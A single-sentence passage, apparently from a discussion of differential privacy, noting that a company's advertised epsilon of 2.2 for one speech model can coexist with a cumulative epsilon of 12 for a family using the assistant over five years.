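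The same company could truthfully advertise an ε of 2.2, the value for one of its speech models, even though the ε for a family that kept the assistant for five years would be 12.
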